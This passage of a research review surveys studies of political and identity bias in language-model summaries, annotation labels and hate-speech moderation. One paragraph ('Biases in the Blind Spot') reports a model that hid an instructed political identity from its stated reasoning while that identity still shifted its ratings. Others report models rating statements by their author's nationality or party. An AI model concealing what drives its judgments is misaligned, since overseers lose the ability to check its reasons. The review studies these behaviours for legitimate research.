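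The earlier formula for correcting a count avoids the problem by using detection and false-alarm rates. FIFO's published agreement figures imply that these are roughly 0.80 and 0.18. With those rates, the formula would correct jury shares of 40 and 80 percent to about 35 and 100 percent. No system is likely to frame every summary, so the jury's error rates probably vary between systems. Even so, systems may well differ more than FIFO's rates suggest.

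The 320 expert-labelled summaries come from 27 systems, and about 12 per system is too few to show how much the error rates vary between systems. All 320 were written by models, so the human rates depend on the assumption that the jury makes the same mistakes with BBC journalists' prose. If the jury is more likely to flag the polished style of a large model, part of the gap between models and people is an artefact.

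FIFO also doesn't record the framing of the source articles, so its rates mix carried-over framing with added framing. The word "scandal" is absent from the human summary of the meat story, but it may have been in the article, since the study came out in 2013, during Europe's horsemeat scandal. To measure added framing, the expert and the jury would have to label each article too, and count only the framing in the summary that was absent from the article.

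There is some reason to think this count would be much lower, since the experts in Liscio and colleagues' study rarely objected to added moral wording in plain summaries. But those experts were looking for one kind of framing, and the study used newer models than FIFO did. FIFO's systems date from 2024 or earlier and go back to GPT-2, so the benchmark can't show how often current models add framing.

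### Summaries of balanced sets of articles

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, April 2026) tested what happens when a model has to combine articles from across the political spectrum. The researchers grouped American news articles by event and kept the 181 events that left, centre and right outlets had all covered, for a total of 742 articles. Thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families summarised the articles on each event.

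In one test, the models received equal numbers of left, centre and right articles in random order. A classifier then measured how much of the summaries leaned each way. By the study's standard, an unbiased model's output would be about a third left, a third centre and a third right.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
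| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.3% | 4.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0% | 8.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |

Across all 13 models, the centre's share was only 4 to 22 percent. Ten models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning text. The exceptions were the smallest Gemma model and the two smallest Qwen models, one of which was almost evenly split.

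The labels for the articles and the summaries came from different places, however. Huang and colleagues labelled each article by its publisher's AllSides rating, but used the classifier for the summaries. They report no check of how the classifier labels the articles themselves. Suppose it handled sentences from the three kinds of outlet as follows (the rates are invented):

| Sentences from | Labelled left | Labelled centre | Labelled right |
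|---|---|---|---|
| Left outlets | 65% | 5% | 30% |
| Centre outlets | 30% | 15% | 55% |
| Right outlets | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| An equal mixture | 37% | 8% | 55% |

A summary that copied the same number of sentences from each side would then score 37, 8 and 55 percent, close to the Llama models' scores, even though it added no framing. The P3SUM results suggest that short texts can cause such errors. The language model that Kennedy and colleagues used to judge summaries tended the opposite way, towards the "centre" label.

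The differences between models are better evidence, because all 13 were given the same articles and the same classifier labeled their text. It labeled 54 percent of the smallest Qwen model's text left-leaning, but only 25 percent of the largest Gemma model's. A constant error in the classifier wouldn't explain that gap, though differences in length or style might explain some of it.

The study's sentiment scores are also easier to interpret because the same classifier scored both the articles and the summaries. Overall, the summaries were slightly less neutral than the articles. In one example, 95 percent of the source sentences about Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US election, were neutral. But two-thirds of the summary's sentences about him were negative. These described his "controversial Russia investigation" and "aggressive tactics",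 while the sources quoted for comparison only reported what he had done.

### Corrective prompts

Huang and colleagues took a medium-sized model from each family and tested four prompts meant to make its summaries fairer. In the first, they told the model to avoid political bias, and in the second, to act as an unbiased assistant. The third contained detailed guidelines, such as representing several viewpoints and acknowledging one-sided articles. In the fourth, they gave the model each publisher's name and political leaning and asked for a proportional summary.

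No prompt worked well on every measure or for every model. The detailed guidelines gave the most consistent improvements. Supplying the publishers' leanings produced the largest gain in neutral tone, but the summaries shared less wording with the articles. Sentiment towards the main people and organisations hardly changed with any prompt, and the summaries tended to name fewer of them.

The researchers also had the largest model in each family compare the family's summaries and pick the fairest. This made Gemma's results worse on most measures, improved the balance between left and right for Llama, and changed little for Qwen. All these results depend on the same classifiers, so a prompt that appears to restore the centre may only have led the model to write sentences that the classifier labels "centre".

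### Why an earlier study found a liberal lean

In October 2024, *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) had reported a lean in the other direction. The researchers collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM 2) summarised each article three times, once with no political instruction, once with an instruction to favour the Democrats and once with an instruction to favour the Republicans.

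The researchers then trained one classifier to tell the default summaries from the pro-Democratic ones, and another to tell them from the pro-Republican ones. Their index is

P = accuracy against pro-Democratic summaries − accuracy against pro-Republican summaries

If the accuracies are 57 and 60 percent, P is −3. The default summaries are then harder to distinguish from the pro-Democratic ones, which counts as a Democratic lean. P averaged −2.83 and was negative for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and topic. PaLM 2's summaries on guns had the largest lean, at −9.49. Vicuna's summaries had almost no lean on average, at −0.04.

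The index depends on how each model writes partisan summaries. If a model exaggerates more when it writes for Republicans, its default summaries will seem more Democratic even if they are fair. Length could also help a classifier tell summaries apart. LLaMA's pro-Republican summaries averaged 169 words, compared with 164 for the pro-Democratic ones and 155 for the default. But length can't explain the lean in general, because PaLM 2 leaned Democratic even though its pro-Democratic summaries differed more in length from its default than its pro-Republican ones did.

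The articles could also have caused some of the lean. Vijay and colleagues gathered them through Google News and didn't balance them by outlet. If more of the articles were liberal than conservative, a model that faithfully carried over their framing would get a negative score. Like FIFO, the index can't distinguish framing carried over from the articles from framing the model added.

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) used a third method and got a different result from the first two. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, they had four models write neutral summaries of centre outlets' reports on 1,018 political events. They then measured how similar each summary was to a left outlet's and a right outlet's report on the same event. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries were slightly closer to the right than GPT-4o mini's,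 by 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

| Study | Articles | Models | Measure of lean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijay and colleagues | Five topics, not balanced by outlet | LLaMA, Mistral, Vicuna, PaLM 2 | Similarity to the model's own partisan summaries | Mostly left |
| Zhang and colleagues | One centre article per event | Qwen2.5, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o mini | Similarity to left and right articles on the event | Nearly balanced |
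| Huang and colleagues | Equal numbers from left, centre and right | Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Classifier trained on labelled news | Mostly right |

These results don't necessarily conflict. Suppose a summary of a debate on guns uses the phrase "gun violence" and quotes two Republican senators and one Democrat. "Gun" and "violence" were among the words most typical of the pro-Democratic summaries, so the index used by Vijay and colleagues could place the summary on the left. A classifier that labels each sentence could place the same summary on the right because of the quotes.

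Only one model, Qwen2.5 7B, appears in two of the studies, and both found it close to even between left and right. Applying all three measures to the same summaries would take little effort. Until somebody does, we can't safely say that language models in general make summaries more liberal or more conservative.

### Swapping the politician's name

A paired test can show that a model treats two politicians differently without anyone having to define a neutral summary. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) replaced one politician's name with the other's in about 158,000 articles that mentioned Trump but not Joe Biden and 86,000 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They then summarised both versions of each article with four systems from before ChatGPT. PreSumm copied whole sentences from the article, while PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet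 wrote their own.

The three systems that wrote their own sentences named Trump less often than Biden in summaries of otherwise identical articles. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" when the article was about Trump. Omitting the word presents him more as an individual than as the head of a government. The pattern was similar when Barack Obama or George W. Bush replaced Trump in the articles. Summaries differed most when the article focused heavily on the politician.

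Zhou and Tan reject the reading that the summaries were "anti-Trump". Leaving out a name can protect a person as well as slight them. With so many articles, even very small differences can be statistically significant. Some of the altered articles also described events that had never happened, such as an impeachment of Biden in 2020, and a system that had learned about both men might reasonably treat those articles differently.

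Most later name-swapping tests don't use summaries. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) swaps politicians' names in single sentences and asks models to classify the sentiment. To avoid impossible events, it excludes sentences that could identify the original politician. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) attributes the same parliamentary motion to different parties and asks models to vote on it. Favourable effects of a party's name were generally small to moderate, varied between models and didn't always follow a left-right pattern. NorskGPT, a Norwegian model, favoured motions attributed to one left-wing party but was biased against a party further to the left and one on the centre right.

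Rickman's study of care notes is the closest successor that tests summaries, though it swapped gender instead of politicians. Gemma also used blunter words for men, tending to write that a man "is disabled" and that a woman "requires assistance". The notes differed only in gender, so the model must have added the contrast. A similar test with politicians and current models would be easy to run, especially with articles about events that could have involved either person.

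### Is training text the cause?

The 2023 test suggests that training text can enter a summary. In 2021, when Biden was president, the three systems that wrote their own sentences still used "Vice President" more often in summaries about him than about Trump. Developers had trained all three to summarise using CNN and Daily Mail articles from 2007 to 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that period. Some of the mentions may refer to Kamala Harris, since Zhou and Tan counted the phrase regardless of whom it described.

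The other detail is the name of Ruben Navarrette, a columnist who had written for CNN. PEGASUS attributed opinions to him in its summary of a Columbus Dispatch article about a Supreme Court ruling on immigration, though he neither wrote the article nor appeared in it. The opinions may have come from the article, but the system probably learned the name from CNN's text. These errors about titles and speakers don't show that a system also picks up a newspaper's way of presenting an issue.

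FIFO reports that models with extra training on XSum's human summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without it. The examples used in training therefore seem to affect how much framing a model adds or keeps. But the extra training also changed the summaries in other ways. The result concerns only the amount of framing after training for a particular task, so it doesn't indicate whether pretraining text pushes summaries towards one side.

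A comparison in the 2024 study suggests that post-training affects the lean of a model's summaries. Vicuna is a LLaMA model that its developers trained further on conversations with ChatGPT. The two models' partisan summaries shared more distinctive words than those of any other pair, yet LLaMA's average lean was −4.86 and Vicuna's was close to zero. If both started from the same pretrained model, pretraining can't explain the difference.

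Huang and colleagues suggest that the small share of centre text could come from pretraining data or from the summarising task itself. Zhang and colleagues presume that models inherit their biases from pretraining data. Neither group varied the training text, and the models they compared differ in pretraining data, post-training and size all at once, so neither could test its explanation.

A better experiment would adapt the one in which Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra pretraining on Chinese state media. Researchers would collect two sets of articles about the same benefit cuts, matched for length and date. One set would present the cuts mainly as relief for taxpayers, and the other mainly as a loss for recipients. Researchers would continue pretraining two copies of the same model, one on each set, then give both identical post-training. Repeating the training several times for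 each set would show how much the results vary by chance.

All the versions would then summarise the same new articles, including a plain report and slanted ones like the Ledger's and the Courier's. Human coders, unaware of which version wrote which summary, would record the framing in each article and summary, and count framing as added only if the article lacked it. If pretraining text causes added framing, the version trained on the taxpayers' angle should add tax relief to its summaries of the plain report more often than the other version does. To compare pretraining with post-training, the researchers could repeat the experiment with post-training examples that favour one angle or the other.

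Suppose one version adds a certain frame to 10 percent of its summaries and the other to 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need to code about 700 summaries from each version, or somewhat fewer if they paired the two versions' summaries of each article in the analysis. At ten minutes per summary, coding all 1,400 would take more than 230 hours, and having a second person code them too would double that.

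## How framing affects classification and moderation

Framing is harder to notice in a label than in a summary, because a label gives the reader only a category and no wording to examine. Someone who reads in a summary that Eastmere's council "pulls a lifeline" from tenants may suspect an angle without having seen either newspaper. But if a platform's model marks a comment about the vote as "hateful" and removes it, the commenter can't tell from the label whether an insult or the mention of a particular group triggered it.

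Labels are easier to test than summaries because two labels either match or differ. The evidence that training text affects labels is also more direct.

### How an association changes a label

A classifier typically computes a score for a text and converts it into a probability. If the score x is the log-odds of "hateful" (the natural logarithm of the odds), the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

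Suppose a moderation system removes any comment it rates more than 50 percent likely to be abusive. The wording of one comment gives log-odds of −0.2, or a probability of 45 percent. But the comment also names a group that often appears near abuse in the training text, and this learned association adds 0.5 to the log-odds. The total is 0.3, or 57 percent, so the system removes the comment. It would have left up the same comment about a group without that association.

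| Comment | Log-odds from wording | Probability | With the association | Effect on label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | −3.0 | 5% | 8% | None |
| Critical | −1.0 | 27% | 38% | None |
| Borderline | −0.2 | 45% | 57% | Becomes "hateful" |
| Openly abusive | 2.0 | 88% | 92% | None |

The association raises the probability for every comment that names the group, but it changes the label only if the wording alone gives log-odds between −0.5 and 0. It therefore has little effect on overall accuracy. If 5,000 of 100,000 comments name the group and 8 percent of those are in that range, 400 labels change. That is about one in twelve of the comments that name the group, but it changes accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

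An association can also lower the score. If the training text mostly treats hostility towards a group as normal political argument, a classifier may miss real abuse of that group.

Language models represent political identity in a form that could affect how they classify text. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to study party differences in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Scores along a single direction in that activity put a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one in the correct order 94.5 percent of the time. Weakening or strengthening the activity along this direction while the model was writing changed its text. Tam didn't test classification, so it is unclear whether a model would use the same information when assigning labels.

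### When the definition is the frame

A model can also apply a definition correctly and still pass on the framing in that definition. Suppose someone comments that Eastmere's subsidised tenants are parasites. One platform defines hate speech as attacks based on race, religion, sex or disability, so its model leaves the comment up. Another platform's definition includes social class, so its model removes the comment. The results differ because the platforms disagree about whether contempt for poor people is the same kind of wrong as contempt for a religion.

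A classifier trained on past moderation decisions can learn the judgments behind them even if nobody wrote those judgments down. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 to predict whether Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia had censored each one. The best classifiers reached an F1 of about 0.93 overall and 0.87 for India. GPT-4o, which had no such training, was right only 53 percent of the time.

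One of the tweets censored in India accused the country of using cluster bombs against civilians in Kashmir. A classifier that flags this tweet is marked correct. Its F1 score measures how closely it matches the censors' decisions, so a high score isn't evidence that those decisions were fair.

### Partisan pretraining and hate-speech labels

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) reported the founding experiment on training text and labels in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They assembled six collections of text of about the same size, with left, centre and right collections from news sites and another three from the discussion site Reddit. They filtered out potentially hateful text to avoid creating hateful models and to test whether text that wasn't openly hateful could still lead to unfair labels. They continued the pretraining of two models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa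 (a 2019 variant of BERT), on each collection.

The researchers used the Political Compass test to see whether the models' politics had changed. The test has 62 statements and gives a social and an economic score, each between −10 and 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, from conservative to liberal. Most other shifts were in the expected direction but small, and training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the model to the extremes.

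For the labelling tests, Feng and colleagues used the original RoBERTa and the four versions further pretrained on left- or right-leaning text. They trained all five the same way on the same examples of hate speech, and separately on examples of misinformation, so the models differed only in their extra pretraining.

All five had almost the same overall accuracy on the main hate-speech test, between 88.3 and 88.8 percent, with hateful and harmless texts weighted equally. Their scores differed more on hate speech aimed at particular groups, shown as percentages in the table.

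| Target | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Asian people | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Latino people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
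| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Both left-leaning versions beat both right-leaning ones on six of the ten targets, by about 1 to 1.5 points on average. Feng and colleagues also conclude that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate speech against men and white people, but the evidence for that is weaker. Both right-leaning versions did better for white people, but one beat its left-leaning counterpart by only 0.1 points. For men, the right-leaning news version did best and the right-leaning Reddit version did worst. These group scores have no margins of error, and differences of a point could easily be partly due to chance.

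Misinformation labels varied more. Accuracy was 88.8 percent for the original model and 86.0 percent for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. The version trained on left-leaning news averaged 91 percent accuracy on items from five right-leaning outlets and 87 percent on items from five left-leaning ones, and the researchers report the opposite pattern for the right-leaning versions. In one pair of examples, both right-leaning versions labeled as true a false item that quoted Donald Trump on record crime, and both left-leaning versions did the same with a false item that quoted Bernie Sanders on water prices. The original model labeled both items false.

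Because only the extra pretraining varied, this is good evidence that such text can change which errors a classifier makes. It is less clear that the text's politics caused the change, because left- and right-leaning communities also discuss different topics in different styles. A model trained on more text about racism may recognise more forms of it, whatever the model's political lean.

Feng and colleagues also combined the partisan versions into one classifier. It scored 90.2 percent on the main hate-speech test, compared with 88.8 for the best single version, and 90.9 percent on misinformation, compared with 88.6. They note that the combined classifier takes more computing and may still need people to settle disagreements.

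Later work gives mixed support. *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2025) tested seven large language models on stance classification, the task of judging whether a text supports or opposes something. Accuracy differed between political tasks, mostly because of the dataset, and the models performed similarly to one another with each of four kinds of prompt. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, because the researchers didn't vary the models' training text, and models with similar overall accuracy can make different errors. It does suggest that commercial and open models differ less from one another than the deliberately partisan versions of RoBERTa did.

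### The same statement from different parties

Party names allow a simpler test, because a researcher can change only the name. The original version of this experiment used people. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the real party names and assigned each statement a random one, or none, so that a sentence might begin "We Greens stand for" or "We Social Democrats stand for". The coders marked each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration and multiculturalism.

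In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled every statement under all five conditions and repeated the task ten times. The table shows how much each party's name changed the log-odds of a more positive label, compared with no name.

| Party | Position | Human coders | Models |
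|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | Left | +1.06 | +2.19 |
| Social Democrats (SPÖ) | Centre-left | 0.00 | +1.03 |
| People's Party (ÖVP) | Centre-right | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party (FPÖ) | Far right | −0.80 | −2.77 |

The Greens' name multiplied the odds of a more positive label by about 3 for the human coders and 9 for the models. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect on the human coders' labels but significantly affected the models' labels.

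The table probably exaggerates the gap between people and models. Ten people disagree with one another for personal reasons, and this random variation pulls log-odds effects towards zero. The models were much more consistent, which makes the same influence look larger. The Greens' name made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to choose "positive", and the Freedom Party's name made them 17.2 points more likely to choose "negative". These effects are still big enough to distort a comparison between parties.

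The party's name mattered most for unclear statements, changing labels more often when the model had called the unnamed version neutral. This is consistent with the log-odds example, since a neutral statement is close to the boundaries with both positive and negative. The Social Democrats' name turned 18 percent of GPT-4o's neutral labels positive and none negative, while the human labels moved in both directions about equally.

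The models' labels still changed with the party name when they were told to ignore the party. Statements attributed to the Greens or the Social Democrats received even more positive labels than under the original instructions.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers then repeated the test with 200 statements on mostly less divisive topics from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases. Adding a party's name made GPT-3.5 more negative and GPT-4o less so, but the effect no longer differed between parties. The models therefore probably associate particular parties with positions on immigration and fill in the expected one, rather than favoring or disfavoring parties whatever the topic. The researchers attribute this to the contexts in which party names appear in pretraining text, but acknowledge that they can't test that explanation.

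A researcher could easily miss the problem when checking a model against human coders. On a scale similar to kappa, GPT-4o's agreement with the coders was 0.68 for statements that carried the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for those that carried the Freedom Party's. Checking only the first group would have made the model look nearly twice as reliable as checking only the second.

The question also frames the answers by putting immigration and multiculturalism on one scale. One manifesto welcomed motivated people who would contribute their skills to Austria and "appreciate our culture and way of life". The models tended to label this passage positive, while the human annotators tended to label it neutral. A party that wants more foreign workers and less cultural diversity has no obvious place on the scale, so either label is defensible.

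### The same statement from different countries

Germani and Spitale reported a much larger paired test in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (November 2025). They had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model each write 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 100 percent under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from France, China or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models in the study. The ratings are scores rather than categories, but a platform that ranks or filters posts by a model's score would have the same problem.

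When no source was given, the models' average agreement with a statement was almost always above 90 percent, whichever model had written it. Attributing the text to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell the most in DeepSeek, the Chinese model, by 6.2 points over all topics. On politics and international relations, it fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (which could be chance) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

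The effect was extreme in some individual cases. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when it came from "a person" and 0 percent when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Its rating of a defence of press freedom fell from 95 to 20 percent for a similar reason.

The effect sometimes went against American authors rather than Chinese ones. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed about one point more when the author was described as Chinese and one to two points less when the author was described as American. On healthcare, agreement was lowest for the American author. Grok 2 rated its agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare at 95 percent when it came from "a person" and 0 percent when it came from "a person from the USA", because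 the statement didn't match the American system.

Germani and Spitale therefore doubt that the models are simply hostile to Chinese people. They suggest that a model treats people as sharing their government's position and marks down a statement that departs from it. If so, the model is rating whether the statement is typical of its supposed author instead of what it was asked to rate. This would be unfair to a Chinese dissident, whose opinions would be marked down because they dissent. The researchers also consider post-training a possible cause, since developers may reward models for caution about official positions.

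The choice of statements affects the size of the results. The models had written the statements and already agreed with nearly all of them, so the ratings had far more room to fall than to rise. Any cue that made a model less certain would have lowered the average. That doesn't explain why statements attributed to a Chinese author usually received lower ratings than those attributed to a French or American one. Statements written by real people might produce different effects because they would be less polished and more one-sided.

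In these examples, the model's explanation revealed the problem, but that may not always happen. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested how much a model agreed with political statements while playing a Democrat or a Republican. When told to hide this identity, the model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, but the Democratic role still raised its agreement by 14.5 points and the Republican role by 23.4. Because the model was following an instruction, the result doesn't show how often models conceal such influences unprompted. It does mean that reading a model's reasons is a weaker check than changing the source and seeing whether the label changes.

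### Hiding the source

AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias*, a press release about the 192,000 ratings, recommends four remedies: removing the source before the model sees the text, running the same request with and without the source, asking for scores on fixed criteria such as evidence and logic, and having a person review the result. Removing the source has the best support, because the Austrian models kept using party names after being told to ignore them. Asking for scores on fixed criteria is also an instruction, so it might fail in the same way.

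Removing a name is often not enough to hide who wrote a text. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer also had to remove gender-sensitive language and references to neighbouring sentences, which could have revealed the party. An article may mention its newspaper's earlier reporting, and a social media post may contain a hashtag or dialect that identifies its author's group. Each deletion also makes the text less like the original.

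The source can also be legitimate context. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example of a politician saying, "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." This might be a promise of help from a left-wing party or a threat from a far-right one. A coder who knows the party will probably understand the sentence better, as long as the party's reputation is accurate and the speaker is typical of the party.

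Whether to show the model a text's source should depend on what the label is meant to measure. Someone studying what an ordinary reader would take from a speech has a good reason to include the speaker, but someone studying whether parties' statements on immigration have changed should leave out the party's name. Otherwise, the model may label this year's statements according to what it learned about the party years ago, which would hide part of a real change in policy.

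Running the task with and without the source's name is useful even when the name belongs in the final version. The blind run shows which texts are unclear on their own, and the difference between the runs shows how many labels depend on the name. A researcher could publish both counts. The model has to label each text twice, but labels are short and take little compute. Most of the work is having people read the texts whose labels changed.

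### Seven moderation systems, one set of sentences

Platforms also have to choose which system applies the label. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems for detecting hate speech. They were OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Google's Perspective API and four general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

The researchers built 1.3 million sentences from templates. Most began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and added a hostile phrase and sometimes a call to action. The groups included races, religions, occupations and political camps. The phrases were the same for every group, so any difference between groups came from the name.

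Average scores for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, on a scale from 0 to 1. This range is hard to interpret because some scores are a system's confidence that a text breaks a rule, while others are ratings of how hateful it is. A 0.6 from one system may mean the same as a 0.9 from another. Comparing scores for two groups within each system avoids much of this problem.

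| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

All six systems rated the same abuse as more hateful when it targeted Christians, and the difference was by far the largest for OpenAI's moderation service. Some difference may be justified, because many hate-speech rules protect religion but not political opinions. Across all seven systems, average scores were highest for sexual orientation (0.82) and race (0.79), and much lower for social class (0.58) and ideology (0.56). This order could come from a definition that protects certain characteristics or from a learned association between certain groups and abuse, and the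 scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

The cutoff between "hateful" and "acceptable" also varied. OpenAI's moderation service appeared to flag everything scoring above 0.40, and Mistral's everything above 0.629. Fasching and Lelkes compared the general models' scores with their yes-or-no answers and found no fixed cutoff, because it changed with the group. For some severe slurs, Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly everything, whatever the score. Even a fixed cutoff doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since the group's name can affect the score itself.

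The systems disagreed more sharply about friendly sentences. Mistral's moderation service gave scores above 0.99 to positive statements about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. For sentences that called people "great" but referred to them with a slur against Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Some systems seem to treat the name or slur as enough for a high score, while OpenAI's service seems to give more weight to the rest of the sentence.

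Fasching and Lelkes call such differences inconsistent protection, which is accurate for a user who moves between platforms. But they gave the general models no definition of hate speech, in order to observe each model's own. Praise for the Klan breaks only some platforms' rules, so part of the disagreement is about what the rule should be. Giving every general model the same written policy would show how much disagreement remains. The test sentences are also artificial, and real abuse often relies on hints and in-jokes that no template contains.

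### Moderators with political personas

An operator can also influence a model's labels by giving it a persona. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues studied this in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (October 2025), using six open models, three of which also handled images. They started with 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, had each model take the Political Compass test as each person, and selected 400 of the most politically extreme personas per model. The models then played these personas while judging whether posts were hateful.

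As in the RoBERTa experiment, overall accuracy hardly changed for the text models. On 10,000 posts from the same hate-speech collection, Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.0 percent without a persona and 78.3 percent on average with one. The share of posts it flagged varied more, from 31.5 percent with right-wing authoritarian personas to 36.7 percent with left-wing libertarian ones. The model's published precision implies that about 200 of the 520 extra posts were hateful by the dataset's labels and about 300 weren't. Whether flagging the extra posts is an improvement depends on how a platform weighs missed abuse against wrongly removed posts.

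The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. The table shows the share of these posts that two sizes of Llama 3.1 flagged when given personas from the economic left and right.

| Target of the post | 8B, left persona | 8B, right persona | 70B, left persona | 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
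| Democrats | 55% | 42% | 65% | 49% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 42% | 61% | 41% |
| Republicans | 51% | 41% | 56% | 68% |
| Conservatives | 56% | 42% | 54% | 62% |
| Right-wingers | 57% | 43% | 63% | 76% |

With a left-wing persona, the smaller model flagged more posts regardless of whom they were about. The larger model's flagging favored its persona's own side, as did Qwen2.5 32B's, though less strongly. Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at adopting a persona and therefore also adopt its partisanship. The evidence covers only three text models from two families, so this is a reasonable guess but not an established trend.

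The study used deliberately extreme personas, such as a far-left moderator, that few platforms would knowingly ask for. A system prompt telling the model to moderate on behalf of a campaign group's members could have a similar but milder effect. Every post in the political test was already labelled hateful, so the study can't show whether a persona also makes a model remove fair criticism of the persona's side. A platform could test for that by including ordinary political arguments about each group.

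### Dialect and toxicity labels

Some of the oldest evidence that classifiers react to who seems to be speaking concerns African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. As Fasching and Lelkes recount, Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that hate-speech systems could penalise its speakers. One cause was human labelling. If annotators mark harmless posts in the dialect as offensive, a classifier trained on those labels learns to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offensiveness. In the log-odds example, the extra 0.5 would then come from the writer's grammar or vocabulary instead of a group's name.

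In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an older but widely used toxicity classifier, on texts in African American English and standard American English. The African American English texts scored 1.8 times as high for toxicity on average and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These ratios don't show how many posts a platform would wrongly remove, because that also depends on the cutoff. For example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.088 is a factor of 8.8 but would change no labels at a cutoff of 0.5. Ghimire uses an interactive tool with an adjustable cutoff to illustrate that whoever sets the cutoff decides how much of the model's bias turns into removed posts, and that a single cutoff for everybody can look neutral while affecting one group more.

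More recent research has largely moved from toxicity labels to chat assistants and the models used to train them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which help steer post-training. These models predicted human preferences 4 percent less accurately on average for texts in African American English. They also often scored such texts below equivalents in mainstream English, and gave higher scores to mainstream replies even when the prompt was in the dialect. An assistant trained with these reward models could learn to treat the dialect as worse writing without being trained on toxicity labels. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares bias from a user's dialect with bias from a stated identity, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines models that change the dialect without flagging the change.

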